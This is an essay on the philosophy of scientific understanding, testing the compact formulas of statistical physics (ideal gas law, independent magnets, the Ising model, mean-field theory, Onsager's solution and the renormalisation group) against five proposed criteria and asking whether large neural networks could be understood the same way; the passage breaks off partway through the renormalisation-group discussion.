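# Whether the compact formulas of statistical physics count as understanding, and whether large neural networks can be understood in the same way

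## What separates understanding a system from predicting it

Statistical physics works out how a large body, such as a gas or a magnet, behaves from the rules that its smallest parts obey. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, too many to follow one by one, but for many such bodies a short formula gives the pressure, energy or magnetisation directly. Large neural networks raise a similar problem. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples. Someone can read every weight and still not know why the network answers as it does. Some theorists hope for a theory of networks in the style of statistical physics. How much such a theory would be worth depends on whether the physicist's formulas let us understand a gas or a magnet, or only predict its behaviour with little calculation.

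A gas in a closed box shows the difference between predicting a system and understanding it. Suppose a programmer writes a simulator that stores the position and velocity of a million particles, moves them forward in small steps and adds up the force of their impacts on the walls. It gives the right pressure, and it correctly gives a higher pressure for a warmer gas. A user who sees only the two numbers knows that the pressure rose but not why. Daniel Bernoulli explained why in 1738. He treated a gas as a very large number of small particles in rapid motion and, as *History and outlook of statistical physics* recounts, derived from their impacts on a piston that the pressure is proportional to the square of their velocities. In this picture, heat is motion, and a faster particle hits the wall harder and more often. The pressure in a box of fixed size must therefore rise with the temperature,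 and one can see this without running a simulation.

The user of the simulator has a prediction, which is a statement about something not yet observed, however it was reached. Bernoulli had an explanation, which Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025) defines as an argument that ends in a statement about the phenomenon and meets a further condition, such as containing a law of nature or describing a cause or mechanism. Understanding is harder to define, but it is roughly the state of someone who has grasped how the thing works. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues note in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) that the philosopher Carl Hempel thought understanding was a psychological by-product of science and of no concern to philosophy. Over the last two decades, other philosophers have tried to say what it consists of.

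### Three accounts of understanding

The philosophers de Regt and Dieks (2003) tied understanding to the intelligibility of theories in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*. They contrast a theory with an oracle whose predictions always come true. Scientists would value the oracle but would still want to grasp how its predictions come about. In the current wording, from *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026), scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and does not contradict itself. Intelligibility is the value scientists place on the qualities that make a theory easier to use.

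This demand comes from how scientists work. They cannot get the explanation of a particular star directly from the general equations. They have to build a model of the star, deciding what to leave out and which approximations to make, and those decisions require a feel for the theory that the equations do not supply. Since this feel depends on training, a theory can be intelligible to one community and not to another. For mathematical theories, Henk de Regt offers a test that an outsider can apply. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences without performing exact calculations. Passing this test is enough to make a theory intelligible, though a theory might also be intelligible in some other way.

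*Analogue Quantum Simulation* (2023) raises the objection that somebody must have gone through the exact calculation before anyone could reason so freely about a gas. That seems right, but the ability can still serve as a test of understanding, however people acquire it. A review of de Regt's *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a more damaging objection. A just-so story, made up afterwards to fit the known facts, can be usable, consistent and in line with the observations, yet it is hard to see why it would give anyone understanding. An explanation also has to be connected to how the system works.

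Physicists have a shorter version of de Regt's check. Richard Feynman, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Paul Dirac* (2015), attributes it to Paul Dirac, who held that he understood an equation if he could work out the character of its solutions without solving it. Feynman added that physical understanding of this kind is inexact and unmathematical, but that physicists need it. *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience* (Gao and Ganguli, 2015) takes the idea from Feynman and applies it to brains. If somebody had a model of a brain circuit in full detail, down to the ion channels, but could predict behaviour only by running the model, Gao and Ganguli would be reluctant to say that anyone understood how the behaviour arises. Physicists understand fluids better in this sense, because they can say a good deal about particular flows without solving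 the Navier–Stokes equations, the basic equations of fluid motion, afresh each time.

Gao and Ganguli then turned to artificial networks, for which experimenters have all the data a neuroscientist could want, including every connection, the activity of every unit, the learning rule and the complete training history. They judged that researchers still lacked a meaningful understanding of how these networks work. Following Feynman's benchmark, they asked whether one can say something about a network's behaviour without simulating it in detail. In 2015 they could already name a few such statements, for example about how the complexity of the functions a network can compute grows with its number of layers.

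Drawing on de Regt and Alison Hills, Claus Beisbart proposed five conditions for understanding, meant to be acceptable to philosophers with different theories of explanation. A person understands why something happened if she has an explanation of it, the explanation is correct (or at least gets the central observations right), she accepts it, she can draw inferences with it, and she has good reason to accept it. These conditions follow the old analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. For Hills, drawing inferences includes being able to say what would have happened if the cause had been slightly different, and what the cause would have been if the outcome had been slightly different. Someone who can recite Bernoulli's argument but cannot say what happens to the pressure when the gas cools does not understand the gas.

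Beisbart applied these conditions to weather forecasts. In 2021, Weyn and colleagues trained an ensemble of 32 networks on past weather, with almost no meteorology built in, and the forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading European model. Written out as an argument, such a forecast starts from the present state of the atmosphere, assumes that the network's function describes how the atmosphere develops, and concludes with tomorrow's values. The assumption may well be true, but without knowing much more about the network, one cannot tell whether it contains a hidden law or mechanism. An ordinary weather simulation also amounts to an argument, but its builders include the Navier–Stokes equations as premises, and those equations explain many flows besides the weather. To judge whether a forecast explains, Beisbart looks for a premise that scientists can recognise as explanatory,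 because accuracy alone does not settle the question.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, start from information theory, where a well-known slogan equates comprehension with compression. They define understanding as follows: a cognitive system understands a domain if and only if it has a mental model that is sensitive to the domain's structure and that helps to predict and compress the data. Prediction and compression go together for a precise reason. If a model gives an outcome the probability P, recording that outcome takes −log₂ P bits, so an outcome with probability 1/2 costs one bit and an outcome with probability 1/1024 costs ten. Better forecasts make for a shorter record. Let L(M) be the length of the description of a model M, and L(D|M) the length of what one must still write down to recover the data D once one has the model. The model compresses the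 data if

L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D).

For a gas, D could be a table of ten thousand pressure readings at different temperatures and volumes. M would be a one-line law, and L(D|M) would cover the temperatures, the volumes and the small deviations from the law. On this account, understanding is deeper when the model is more compressed, predicts new data more accurately and covers a wider range of data. Queloz and Beckmann illustrate these degrees of understanding with astronomy. Tycho Brahe had tables of planetary positions, Johannes Kepler reduced them to three laws, and Isaac Newton's laws also covered moons, comets and falling bodies.

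Queloz and Beckmann value short models for a social reason. People need to know whom to trust and learn from, and they cannot watch everybody's performance for years, so they test for understanding by asking for the principle or posing a what-if question. An expert who wants to pass the test, or to teach, does best with a few principles that she can state. But Queloz and Beckmann do not equate understanding with compression. A stenographer who copied Brahe's tables in shorthand would compress them by exploiting regularities in the notation, and would learn nothing about planets. The shortest foundation is also not always the most useful. Jean Nicod showed in 1917 that a single axiom with a single connective is enough for propositional logic, but ordinary reasoning in that form becomes so long that hardly anyone could follow it.

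### Where the accounts disagree

For de Regt and Beisbart, understanding requires a person who sees the consequences, accepts the explanation and uses it. Queloz and Beckmann's definition mentions only a cognitive system, and they allow for "opaque understanding", which is high predictive power in a model too complicated for anyone to display or teach. They place many deep-learning systems in this category. By their definition a weather network might understand the weather even if no meteorologist has learned anything from it, whereas by de Regt's it would be another oracle. The dispute is partly about the word "understanding", because both sides would agree that the forecasts are good and that nobody can say how they arise. But if the question is whether people can understand a network, the definition has to keep the condition about people.

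The other disagreement is over whether understanding requires truth. The ideal gas consists of point particles that exert no forces on one another, and no such gas exists. Catherine Elgin, in *True Enough* (2017), holds that such idealisations can still give understanding. Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, reached a similar view by studying brain–machine interfaces, which use signals from the motor cortex to move a cursor or a robotic limb. For nearly three decades, engineers decoded those signals with an algorithm from 1986. It assumes that a typical neuron's firing rate follows a cosine curve as the intended direction of movement changes, and that the neurons' preferred directions are spread evenly. Researchers now think both assumptions are false. The algorithm is easy to grasp, while later decoders predict better but are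 more opaque. Chirimuuta reasons that if understanding came from representing the data as accurately as possible, it should have grown as accuracy improved. De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, likewise makes intelligibility the crucial condition for understanding and accepts idealised and even fictional models.

Factivists hold that understanding must rest on facts. Hills, for example, requires the explanation to be true. Factivists have a good reply about the gas, which is that no physicist believes molecules are points, only that their size hardly affects the pressure in a thin gas, and this is true. The reply is harder to make for the decoder. Its assumption about preferred directions made reconstructions of past movements from recordings visibly worse, though it did less harm in live use because the brain compensated for the error. Beisbart leaves the dispute open and rules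 out only explanations that are wrong in every respect. The gas example suggests a practical compromise of accepting a false description as long as one knows where its falsehoods begin to matter.

### The partition function

The central formula of statistical physics is the partition function, Z. A microstate is a full specification of every part of a system, such as the position and velocity of every molecule in a gas or the direction of every spin (atomic magnet) in a piece of iron. Each microstate s has an energy E(s). At temperature T,

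Z = Σₛ exp(−E(s)/kT),

where the sum runs over all microstates and k, Boltzmann's constant, converts temperature into energy. In a cold system the microstates of high energy add almost nothing to the sum, and in a hot one they add more. Any single term divided by Z is the probability of finding the system in that microstate.

The use of Z lies in how it changes with temperature. Write β for 1/kT and take the derivative of the logarithm of Z:

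d(log Z)/dβ = −(1/Z) Σₛ E(s) exp(−βE(s)) = −⟨E⟩.

Every energy in the sum stands multiplied by the probability of its microstate, so the result is the average energy ⟨E⟩ with a minus sign. A second derivative gives

d²(log Z)/dβ² = ⟨E²⟩ − ⟨E⟩²,

which is the variance of the energy, the usual measure of how far it fluctuates around its average. Together the two results have a consequence that an experimenter can check. The average energy rises, per degree of warming, by the variance divided by kT². Anyone who knows how strongly the energy of an undisturbed system fluctuates can therefore work out how the system will respond to a little heat.

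All this assumes that someone can compute the sum Z. A hundred spins that each point up or down have 2¹⁰⁰ microstates, about 10³⁰, and a machine that added a billion billion terms a second would need about 40,000 years. The definition of Z fits on one line for every system, including systems nobody knows anything else about. The hard part is finding a closed form, a formula that one can evaluate without going through every microstate, or at least a good approximation to one.

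### Five tests

None of these authors proposes a checklist, and the list that follows is new here, though each item on it comes from one or more of them. A description of a system gives understanding to the extent that it meets these tests:

1. It is compact. It is far shorter than a record of the system's parts or of its behaviour, as Queloz and Beckmann expect of a good model.
2. It is derived. It follows from the rules of the parts, whereas a curve that someone has fitted to the behaviour of the whole does not, however close the fit. Just-so stories fail here, and so does the bare assumption that a weather network's function is right.
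3. It answers new questions. One can use it to say what would happen under changed conditions, which is the ability that Hills requires and that Queloz and Beckmann list among the signs of understanding.
4. It is graspable. A person with the right training can see its main consequences without a full calculation, as de Regt and Dirac ask.
5. It states its limits. It comes with an account of where it fails. Queloz and Beckmann observe that the errors of someone who understands follow a pattern, which reflects the limits of her assumptions, while the errors of someone who does not are erratic.

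Most of these tests are matters of degree, and a description can pass some and fail others. The gas simulator's program is short and follows from the laws of motion, and the user can run it for any temperature. It fails on graspability because she cannot see the outcome before the run ends. That failure depends partly on the user, and can change with practice. De Regt and colleagues count a simulation in astrophysics as intelligible once scientists can recognise how the model's assumptions shape the results, which some do by picturing the system as it evolves and others by mathematical derivation. A factivist would probably give most weight to derivation, and Queloz and Beckmann could drop graspability when a machine is doing the understanding. Keeping the tests separate makes it possible to say what a theory of a network achieves without first settling what "understanding" should mean.

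### Understanding a network, and understanding the world with one

Beisbart asked whether people who learn from a neural network that a storm is coming thereby understand why it comes. Here the network is an instrument for understanding the storm, and whether anyone understands the network itself is a separate question. Krenn and colleagues called AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, an oracle that does not directly provide new scientific understanding. They were writing about the understanding of proteins, not of AlphaFold.

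People can understand a model without understanding the phenomenon it represents, and vice versa. Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that scientists can use a model to understand a phenomenon even if the model is neither simple nor transparent. Conversely, a researcher might understand every step of a small network she trained on an invented task and learn nothing about the world outside it. Sometimes one kind of understanding leads to the other. In 2023, Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of the planets, searched for an equation that matched what it computed, and found Newton's law of gravitation. However, they had built Newton's second and third laws into the network from the start, and Beisbart sums up the case as "explanation in, explanation out".

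The question here is whether people can understand the network itself. The parts are its units and weights, and the whole is its behaviour. Physicists had to discover the forces between molecules by experiment, but a network's exact and complete rules are already recorded. This is why Chirimuuta thinks it is wrong to call networks literal black boxes. A description of a network is derived if it follows from the weights, or from the data and training procedure that produced them. Changed conditions are new inputs, altered weights or a different training set.

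## The ideal gas and independent magnets: the standard at its strongest

The partition function is easiest to compute when the parts of a system exert no forces on one another. Widely spaced atomic magnets and a thin gas in a box both nearly meet this condition. For each, the sum over microstates reduces to one short formula, so these descriptions should pass the five tests if any do.

### A hundred magnets

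Take a hundred atomic magnets, each of which can point either along an external magnetic field B or against it. A magnet of strength μ has energy −μB when it points along the field and +μB when it points against it. Write x for μB/kT, which compares the pull of the field with the thermal agitation that disturbs it. The partition function of one magnet has two terms:

Z₁ = exp(x) + exp(−x) = 2 cosh x.

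Two magnets have four microstates. If both point along the field, the term is exp(2x); if both point against it, exp(−2x); and each of the two mixed microstates adds exp(0) = 1. The total, exp(2x) + 2 + exp(−2x), is the square of Z₁. The same thing happens with any number of magnets, because their energies add and the exponential of a sum is a product. For N magnets, then,

Z = (2 cosh x)ᴺ.

With N = 100, this replaces a sum of 2¹⁰⁰ terms.

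Let M be the number of magnets pointing along the field minus the number pointing against it. Each microstate contributes exp(xM) to Z, so derivatives with respect to x yield the average and variance of M, just as derivatives with respect to β yielded those of the energy:

⟨M⟩ = d(log Z)/dx = N tanh x

variance of M = d²(log Z)/dx² = N(1 − tanh² x).

At x = 0.5, tanh x is about 0.46. The average total is therefore about 46, with roughly 73 magnets along the field and 27 against it. The variance is about 79 and the standard deviation about 9, so a single measurement would usually give a total between 37 and 55.

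The formula also covers every other field and temperature. In a weak field tanh x is nearly equal to x, so the alignment is proportional to the field and inversely proportional to the temperature. Pierre Curie had found this rule by experiment in 1895. In a strong field the curve flattens, since no more than N magnets can line up. Doubling the field from x = 0.5 to x = 1 raises the total from 46 to 76, less than the 92 that doubling would give. Halving the temperature has the same effect, because field and temperature enter only through their ratio.

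Larger samples are more predictable. The average total grows in proportion to N and the spread only in proportion to √N, because the deviations of independent magnets largely cancel. At x = 0.5, the spread is 19% of the average total for a hundred magnets, 1.9% for ten thousand, and about two parts in a hundred billion for 10²². These relative fluctuations vanish in the limit of infinitely many parts, which physicists call the thermodynamic limit.

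### The gas law

The ideal gas needs one more step, from Z to the pressure. Doyle, Egan and colleagues, in *Non-Factive Understanding*, set out the derivation in order to see which of its premises are false. They assume N identical molecules that do not interact. The energy of each depends on its speed and not on where it is, so the sum over its possible positions gives a factor proportional to the volume V, and the sum over its possible velocities gives some function f(T) of the temperature. Since the molecules are independent, the factors multiply:

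Z = Vᴺ f(T)ᴺ / N!

The division by N! makes up for counting the same arrangement again whenever two identical molecules trade places.

The free energy F is −kT log Z. When a gas expands slowly at constant temperature, its free energy falls by the amount of work that it does on the walls, and for a small expansion dV this work is P dV. The pressure is therefore

P = −dF/dV = kT d(log Z)/dV.

The logarithm of Z is N log V plus terms that do not contain V. Its derivative is N/V, and so

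PV = NkT.

For a litre of gas with 2.4 × 10²² molecules at 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, the formula gives about 100,000 pascals, which is ordinary atmospheric pressure.

The derivation also shows that the mass of the molecules does not affect the pressure, because mass appears only in f(T), which drops out. Equal numbers of helium and nitrogen molecules therefore exert the same pressure in boxes of equal volume at the same temperature. When the molecules are single atoms, f(T) is proportional to T^(3/2). The average energy is then (3/2)NkT, and the energy fluctuates around it with a relative spread of √(2/(3N)), about five parts in a trillion for the litre of gas.

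### The case for calling this understanding

De Regt and Dieks used the kinetic theory of gases as an example of an intelligible theory. Anyone who understands Bernoulli's picture can see that pushing in the piston at constant temperature raises the pressure, because the molecules have less far to travel between the walls, and can then ask what happens if half the molecules leak away. De Regt and Dieks also hoped their account would reconcile two rival views of explanation, the view that explaining means tracing causes and mechanisms and the view that it means bringing many phenomena under a few principles. The gas can be explained in both ways. The molecules' impacts on the piston are the mechanism, and the partition function puts the gas and the magnets under one rule, even though the magnets involve no such impacts.

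But the derivation has a false premise, since real molecules attract one another and collide all the time. The philosopher Michael Strevens argues that the falsehood is useful. *Idealisations in Economics*, a blog post, recounts his example, in which the standard explanation of Boyle's law uses a model whose molecules never collide. The law says that pressure times volume stays roughly constant when the temperature does. Since the model still yields the law, collisions make no difference to it. For Strevens, the factors that an idealised model distorts are "explanatory irrelevancies", a phrase that *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* quotes as the standard view. Someone who knows that collisions can be left out knows more about gases than someone who simulates every collision but cannot tell which ones matter.

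*Models Don't Decompose That Way* attacks this standard view on the ground that many idealisations distort features that do make a difference. For the gas, at least, physicists can check. With forces between the molecules included, the gas law becomes the first term of a series, the virial expansion:

PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

Here B comes from interactions between pairs of molecules, C from triplets, and so on. For a given quantity of gas, all the corrections shrink as the volume grows. The assumption of no forces is therefore safe in a thin gas, and B gives a first estimate of the error in a denser one.

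Doyle and colleagues accept this mathematics but deny that it gives a better understanding of the ideal gas law. They argue that the longer derivation shows more clearly why interactions are irrelevant, while the shorter one shows more clearly that they are irrelevant and is easier to follow. They add that the longer derivation also relies on idealisation, because the corrections vanish entirely only when the volume and the number of molecules go to infinity. This last point seems less serious than they make it, because a physicist who wants the pressure to within one part in a thousand only needs the corrections to be small, which does not require an infinite volume. If understanding includes knowing where a description fails, the longer derivation also does better, because the shorter one does not show how far to trust its result.

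The assumption that particles don't interact can be useful even where it is false. The atoms in liquid helium-4 clearly do interact, but treating it as a quantum gas without interactions predicts a transition to a new phase at 3.3 kelvin. Helium actually becomes a superfluid, which flows without friction, at 2.17 kelvin. The theory therefore correctly predicts a transition but overestimates its temperature by about half.

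### Why the Boltzmann distribution holds

Both calculations took for granted the Boltzmann distribution, the rule behind Z that gives each microstate a probability proportional to exp(−E/kT). Josiah Willard Gibbs built the modern formalism around this rule but, according to *The different paths to entropy* (2012), proposed it "apparently without justification". Textbooks usually derive it from a simpler assumption. They treat the system and its surroundings as one isolated whole, and assume that all microstates of the whole with the same total energy are equally probable. If the system has energy E, the surroundings have that much less, and the number of microstates open to them falls by the factor exp(−E/kT). The probability of the system's microstate falls by the same factor. This derivation does not explain why the microstates of the whole should be equally probable, or why a gas that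 starts in one corner of its box should ever fill it.

If the molecules in the derivation never collided and only bounced off smooth, rigid walls, each would keep its initial speed forever, and the speeds would never settle into the Boltzmann distribution. Doyle and colleagues even call the assumption of no interactions internally inconsistent, since a gas needs some interaction to reach the equilibrium in which its pressure and temperature are well defined. Strevens's claim that collisions make no difference must therefore be restricted to the gas law itself, because collisions do affect whether a gas comes to obey it.

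One classical answer appeals to ergodicity. A system is ergodic if, from almost every starting point, the long-run fraction of time it spends in any region of its space of microstates equals the fraction of the space that the region occupies. Equilibrium microstates fill nearly the whole space, so an ergodic system is nearly always in equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* lists several objections, including that many systems to which physicists successfully apply statistical mechanics are not ergodic, among them solids and even the ideal gas, and that the definition concerns infinitely long times, whereas real gases settle quickly. In 1949 Aleksandr Khinchin solved part of the problem by showing that, for large systems and for quantities that are sums of one contribution per particle, the long-run average agrees with the calculated one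 from most starting points, whether or not the system is ergodic. He thought the restriction to sums too narrow for realistic systems, but the total alignment of independent magnets is such a sum.

Supporters of the typicality account rely more directly on the size of the equilibrium region. Even with only a hundred molecules, just one in 2¹⁰⁰ of the possible arrangements has all of them in the left half of the box. A gas that starts in such a state, they argue, will almost certainly move into a typical one and stay there for a very long time. Roman Frigg and Jos Uffink object that a region's size alone doesn't make anything move into it, so the argument also needs an assumption about the dynamics. Dustin Lazarovici and Paula Reichert disagree. The collisionless gas supports the objection, because its molecules' speeds never change.

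A third group, following Edwin Jaynes, takes the probabilities to describe what we know about the gas. On this view, the Boltzmann distribution is the one that assumes the least beyond the known average energy. Critics reply that a kettle boils because of what its molecules do, regardless of what anyone knows about them.

None of these answers has won general agreement. *The Fundamental Concepts of Classical Equilibrium Statistical Mechanics* says that justifying equilibrium theory from the underlying dynamics is the field's basic open problem. Physicists therefore understand how the pressure of an ideal gas depends on volume and temperature in equilibrium, but understand less well why the gas reaches equilibrium. They can understand the first without the second, just as chemists used atoms to explain a great deal before anyone could explain atoms themselves.

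### One gas and many imagined gases

Gibbs interpreted the probabilities using an ensemble, an infinite collection of copies of the whole system, each in a different microstate. Erwin Schrödinger called them "mental copies of the one system under consideration". Both calculations average over such a collection, but the laboratory contains one box of gas. Roman Frigg's *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) asks what we can learn about the real system from the properties of a fictional collection. Textbooks often answer with an averaging principle, according to which an experimenter observes the ensemble average. Frigg and Werndl (2018), in *Can Somebody Please Say What Gibbsian Statistical Mechanics Says?*, argue that what the theory implies about the world remains unclear until someone establishes when this principle holds or finds a substitute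 for it.

Wallace (2024), in *What Gibbsian Statistical Mechanics Says*, replies that the theory assigns probabilities to the states of individual systems and needs no collection of copies. For large systems, the law of large numbers turns these probabilities into near-certainties. For a hundred magnets, the average of 46 is a poor forecast of any single inspection. But for 10²² magnets at x = 0.5, a bound that uses only the variance shows that the chance of the total differing from its average by more than one part in a million is below one in a billion. Almost every imagined copy has practically the same magnetisation, so it matters little which one is real.

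That seems a sufficient answer for quantities that fluctuate so little, if the probabilities are right. It does not explain what a probability means for molecules that follow deterministic laws, or justify the Boltzmann distribution. It also covers only averages, so nobody can tell from the formula which 27 of the hundred magnets point the wrong way.

### Parts that are alike and independent

The last objection is that these examples are too easy. An Oxford lecture on thermal physics, *The structure of scientific reasoning and the nature of the physical world*, lists the assumptions behind the gas argument: a large, fixed number of parts that move independently and are all the same. Because the parts are independent, Z splits into one factor per part, and because they are the same, the factors are equal, so Z can be written as a single function raised to the power N.

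Suppose each magnet had its own strength μᵢ. Z would still be a product, because the magnets are independent, and the average total would be the sum of tanh(μᵢB/kT) over the magnets. This is exact and quick to compute, but using it would require all N strengths, or at least their statistical distribution. If the magnets also acted on their neighbours, as they do in the Ising model, the energy would no longer be a sum of separate contributions and Z would no longer be a product of single-magnet terms. In a trained neural network the weights have different values, and the effect of changing one depends on many others. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording argue that the comparison with gases fails even for brains.

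The objection is right about how far the two calculations reach. But it does not show that physicists fail to understand the gas, just as the difficulty of predicting three orbiting bodies does not show that they fail to understand two. The success of statistical physics with gases is still weak evidence by itself that networks will have a similar theory. Anyone who expects one has to say what will replace the independence and likeness of the parts.

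### Results on the five tests

Both formulas are clearly compact, and both are derived from the energies of the parts. The derivations also assume the Boltzmann distribution, which physicists can give reasons for but have not established from the laws of motion. The Redlich–Kwong equation, which scientists often use for gases above the critical temperature, is about as short as the gas law but fails the test of derivation from the parts, because its two constants come from measurements of each gas's critical point and not from the forces between molecules.

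Physicists can use both formulas to answer new questions about any field, temperature, volume or number of parts, as long as the system has time to settle. They can also grasp both formulas. For example, they can foresee that the magnets will line up fully at low temperatures and point in random directions at high temperatures, and they need the calculation only for the values in between.

The limits of both formulas can be found only in their derivations. The gas law fails when the molecules are so close together that the virial corrections matter, or when two of them have an appreciable chance of occupying the same quantum state. The formula for the magnets fails when the interaction energy between neighbours is no longer small compared with kT. This happens in any real magnetic material that is cooled enough, because the thermal agitation weakens while the forces between the atoms remain.

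## The Ising model: an exact formula is neither necessary nor sufficient

In a piece of iron the atomic magnets act on their neighbours, and at low enough temperatures they line up even without an external field. The Ising model is the simplest description of this behaviour. It places a spin on every point of a grid, and each spin s is either +1 (up) or −1 (down). The energy is

E = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of neighbours and J is a positive number, the strength of the coupling. A pair that agrees contributes −J and a pair that disagrees contributes +J, so spins lower their energy by agreeing.

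The magnetisation m is the average of all the spins. It is an order parameter, one of a few numbers that summarise the collective state of a large system. At very high temperatures m is zero, and at zero temperature all the spins agree and m is +1 or −1. Physicists want to know whether the grid starts to magnetise at some definite temperature between these extremes, and how fast m grows below it. They can answer with a rough approximation, an exact formula for the square grid, or a method that studies the grid at larger and larger scales.

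### Replacing the neighbours by their average

Take one spin with z neighbours. There are two in a chain, four on a square grid and six on a cubic one. The sum of the neighbouring spins fluctuates, but mean-field theory replaces it with its average, zm. The chosen spin then behaves like an independent magnet in a field, with zJm in place of μB, and its average is tanh(zJm/kT). Since it is no different from any other spin, its average must also be m:

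m = tanh(zJm/kT).

The value m = 0 always solves this equation. Let a stand for zJ/kT. When m is small, tanh(am) is close to am − (am)³/3, so any other small solution satisfies m² ≈ 3(a − 1)/a³, which is positive only if a is greater than 1. The grid therefore magnetises below the temperature at which kT = zJ. Just below that temperature, m grows as the square root of the distance from it. This power, 1/2, is the magnetisation exponent, one of several critical exponents that describe how quantities behave near a transition.

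The idea behind the mean-field equation is easy to grasp. Each spin helps to align its neighbours, which in turn help to align it, and below a certain temperature this feedback sustains itself. But the equation's predictions are inaccurate. It puts the transition on the square grid at kT/J = 4, while the exact value is 2.269, and it predicts a transition at kT/J = 2 for the chain, which has none.

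Hohm (2026), in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, proves this by working out Z for a chain closed into a ring. With K for J/kT, the result is

Z = (2 cosh K)ᴺ + (2 sinh K)ᴺ.

In a long chain the first term dominates, and log Z per spin approaches log(2 cosh K), which changes smoothly at every temperature above zero. A simpler argument shows why. Flipping every spin to the right of some point in an open chain breaks only one pair and raises the energy by 2J, however long the chain is. Such a break can occur at about N places, so in a long enough chain thermal agitation will always produce some.

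On a square grid, by contrast, flipping a patch of spins with a boundary of length L raises the energy by 2JL. A boundary can continue in at most three directions at each step, so the number of possible boundaries grows no faster than about 3ᴸ, while the Boltzmann factor of each is exp(−2JL/kT). Below about kT/J = 1.8, the factor shrinks faster than the number grows. Long boundaries are then rare, and at low enough temperatures most spins keep pointing the same way. Rudolf Peierls gave this argument in 1936, eight years before anyone had an exact formula for the square grid, and it explains why the grid can magnetise when the chain cannot.

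Mean-field theory misses this difference because it ignores the way neighbouring spins fluctuate together. It becomes exact in the Curie–Weiss model, where every spin interacts equally with every other, with a strength proportional to 1/N. Hohm shows that the energy then depends only on m. The weight of each value of m is the number of microstates with that value times their Boltzmann factor, and for large N the largest weight dominates the sum. Finding the maximum again gives an equation of the form m = tanh(am). The mean-field equation is therefore exact for a model in which distance does not matter, but that does not make it accurate for the square grid.

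### What Onsager's solution gives

In 1944 Lars Onsager found Z for the square grid without an external field. In the thermodynamic limit,

(log Z)/N = log 2 + (1/8π²) ∬ log[cosh² 2K − sinh 2K (cos θ₁ + cos θ₂)] dθ₁ dθ₂,

where both angles run from 0 to 2π. A double integral that a computer evaluates in an instant replaces a sum over 2ᴺ microstates. The transition is also visible in the formula. The expression in square brackets is smallest when both angles are zero, where it equals (sinh 2K − 1)². It reaches zero only if sinh 2K = 1, and at that point the result stops being smooth. Solving for the temperature gives kT/J = 2/log(1 + √2), or about 2.269.

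Onsager later announced a formula for the magnetisation below the transition, which C. N. Yang proved in 1952:

m = (1 − (sinh 2K)⁻⁴)^(1/8).

At kT/J = 2 the exact formula gives a magnetisation of 0.91, not far from the 0.96 of mean-field theory. Near the transition the two theories differ much more, because the exact exponent is 1/8. Halving a small remaining distance to the transition temperature reduces the magnetisation by 29% according to mean-field theory but by only 8% according to the exact formula. The grid therefore keeps most of its magnetisation until very near the transition, and then loses it abruptly.

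Even the exact transition temperature did not require the full solution. Hendrik Kramers and Gregory Wannier had found it in 1941 by writing Z both as a sum over closed loops on the grid, where each step contributes a factor tanh K, and as a sum over the boundaries between up and down regions, where each step contributes exp(−2K). On a square grid these boundaries are closed loops too, so every high temperature has a low-temperature partner with essentially the same sum. If there is only one transition, it must lie at the temperature that is its own partner, where tanh K = exp(−2K), which gives 2.269 again. Onsager's solution removed the need to assume a single transition.

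The exact solution for the square grid did not explain why different systems share the same exponents. On a triangular grid, an exact calculation puts the transition at kT/J = 3.64, but the magnetisation exponent is 1/8, as it is on the square grid. The two solutions show that the exponents agree, but not why the shape of the grid affects the transition temperature and not the exponent.

Real materials agree in the same way. At the critical point of a fluid, the difference in density between liquid and vapour disappears. In 1945 Edward Guggenheim plotted this difference for eight substances, including neon, nitrogen and methane, and found that they followed nearly the same curve, with an exponent of about 1/3. Uniaxial magnets, in which the spins favour a single axis, have practically the same exponent. *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* (2024) lists these magnets and the critical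 point of water among the systems that the three-dimensional Ising model describes. When systems with different parts share large-scale behaviour in this way, physicists call it universality.

### The renormalisation group

The explanation came from Leo Kadanoff, who in 1966 proposed treating blocks of spins as single spins, and from Kenneth Wilson, who turned the idea into a method of calculation in the early 1970s. Physicists divide the grid into blocks, say three spins by three, and give each block one new spin that points the way most of its members do. They shrink the picture so that the blocks are as close together as the old spins were, and work out the energy function for the block spins by adding up the Boltzmann factors of all the microstates that fit a given arrangement of block spins. The result is another model of spins on a grid, with new couplings, so they can repeat the procedure,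 which is called the renormalisation group. It turns a question about a huge number of spins into one about how a few couplings change from step to step.

The steps are easiest to follow in the chain, where one can keep every second spin instead of taking a majority. Hohm sums over the spin between two survivors and finds that they now interact with a coupling

K′ = ½ log cosh 2K.

Starting from K = 1, the coupling falls to 0.66, then 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01. It also tends to zero from any other finite starting value. On large scales the chain therefore looks like a set of independent spins and cannot magnetise. This argument doesn't require the exact solution, which gives the same result.

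On the square grid, summing over one spin links all four of its neighbours. It creates couplings between diagonal neighbours and among groups of four, and further steps create more of them without end. Hohm makes the problem manageable by keeping only K and a diagonal coupling L and by assuming that both are small:

K′ = 2K² + L

L′ = K².

A step leaves the couplings K = 1/3 and L = 1/9 unchanged, so this point is called a fixed point. Near it, a deviation in one combination of the couplings grows by a factor of 1.72 at each step and is about 230 times as large after ten steps. A deviation in another combination shrinks to 0.39 of its size at each step, and less than a ten-thousandth of it remains after ten. Deviations that grow are called relevant, and those that shrink are called irrelevant. The temperature controls the relevant deviation, so an experimenter has to tune the temperature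 to reach the transition, but the irrelevant deviations shrink without tuning.

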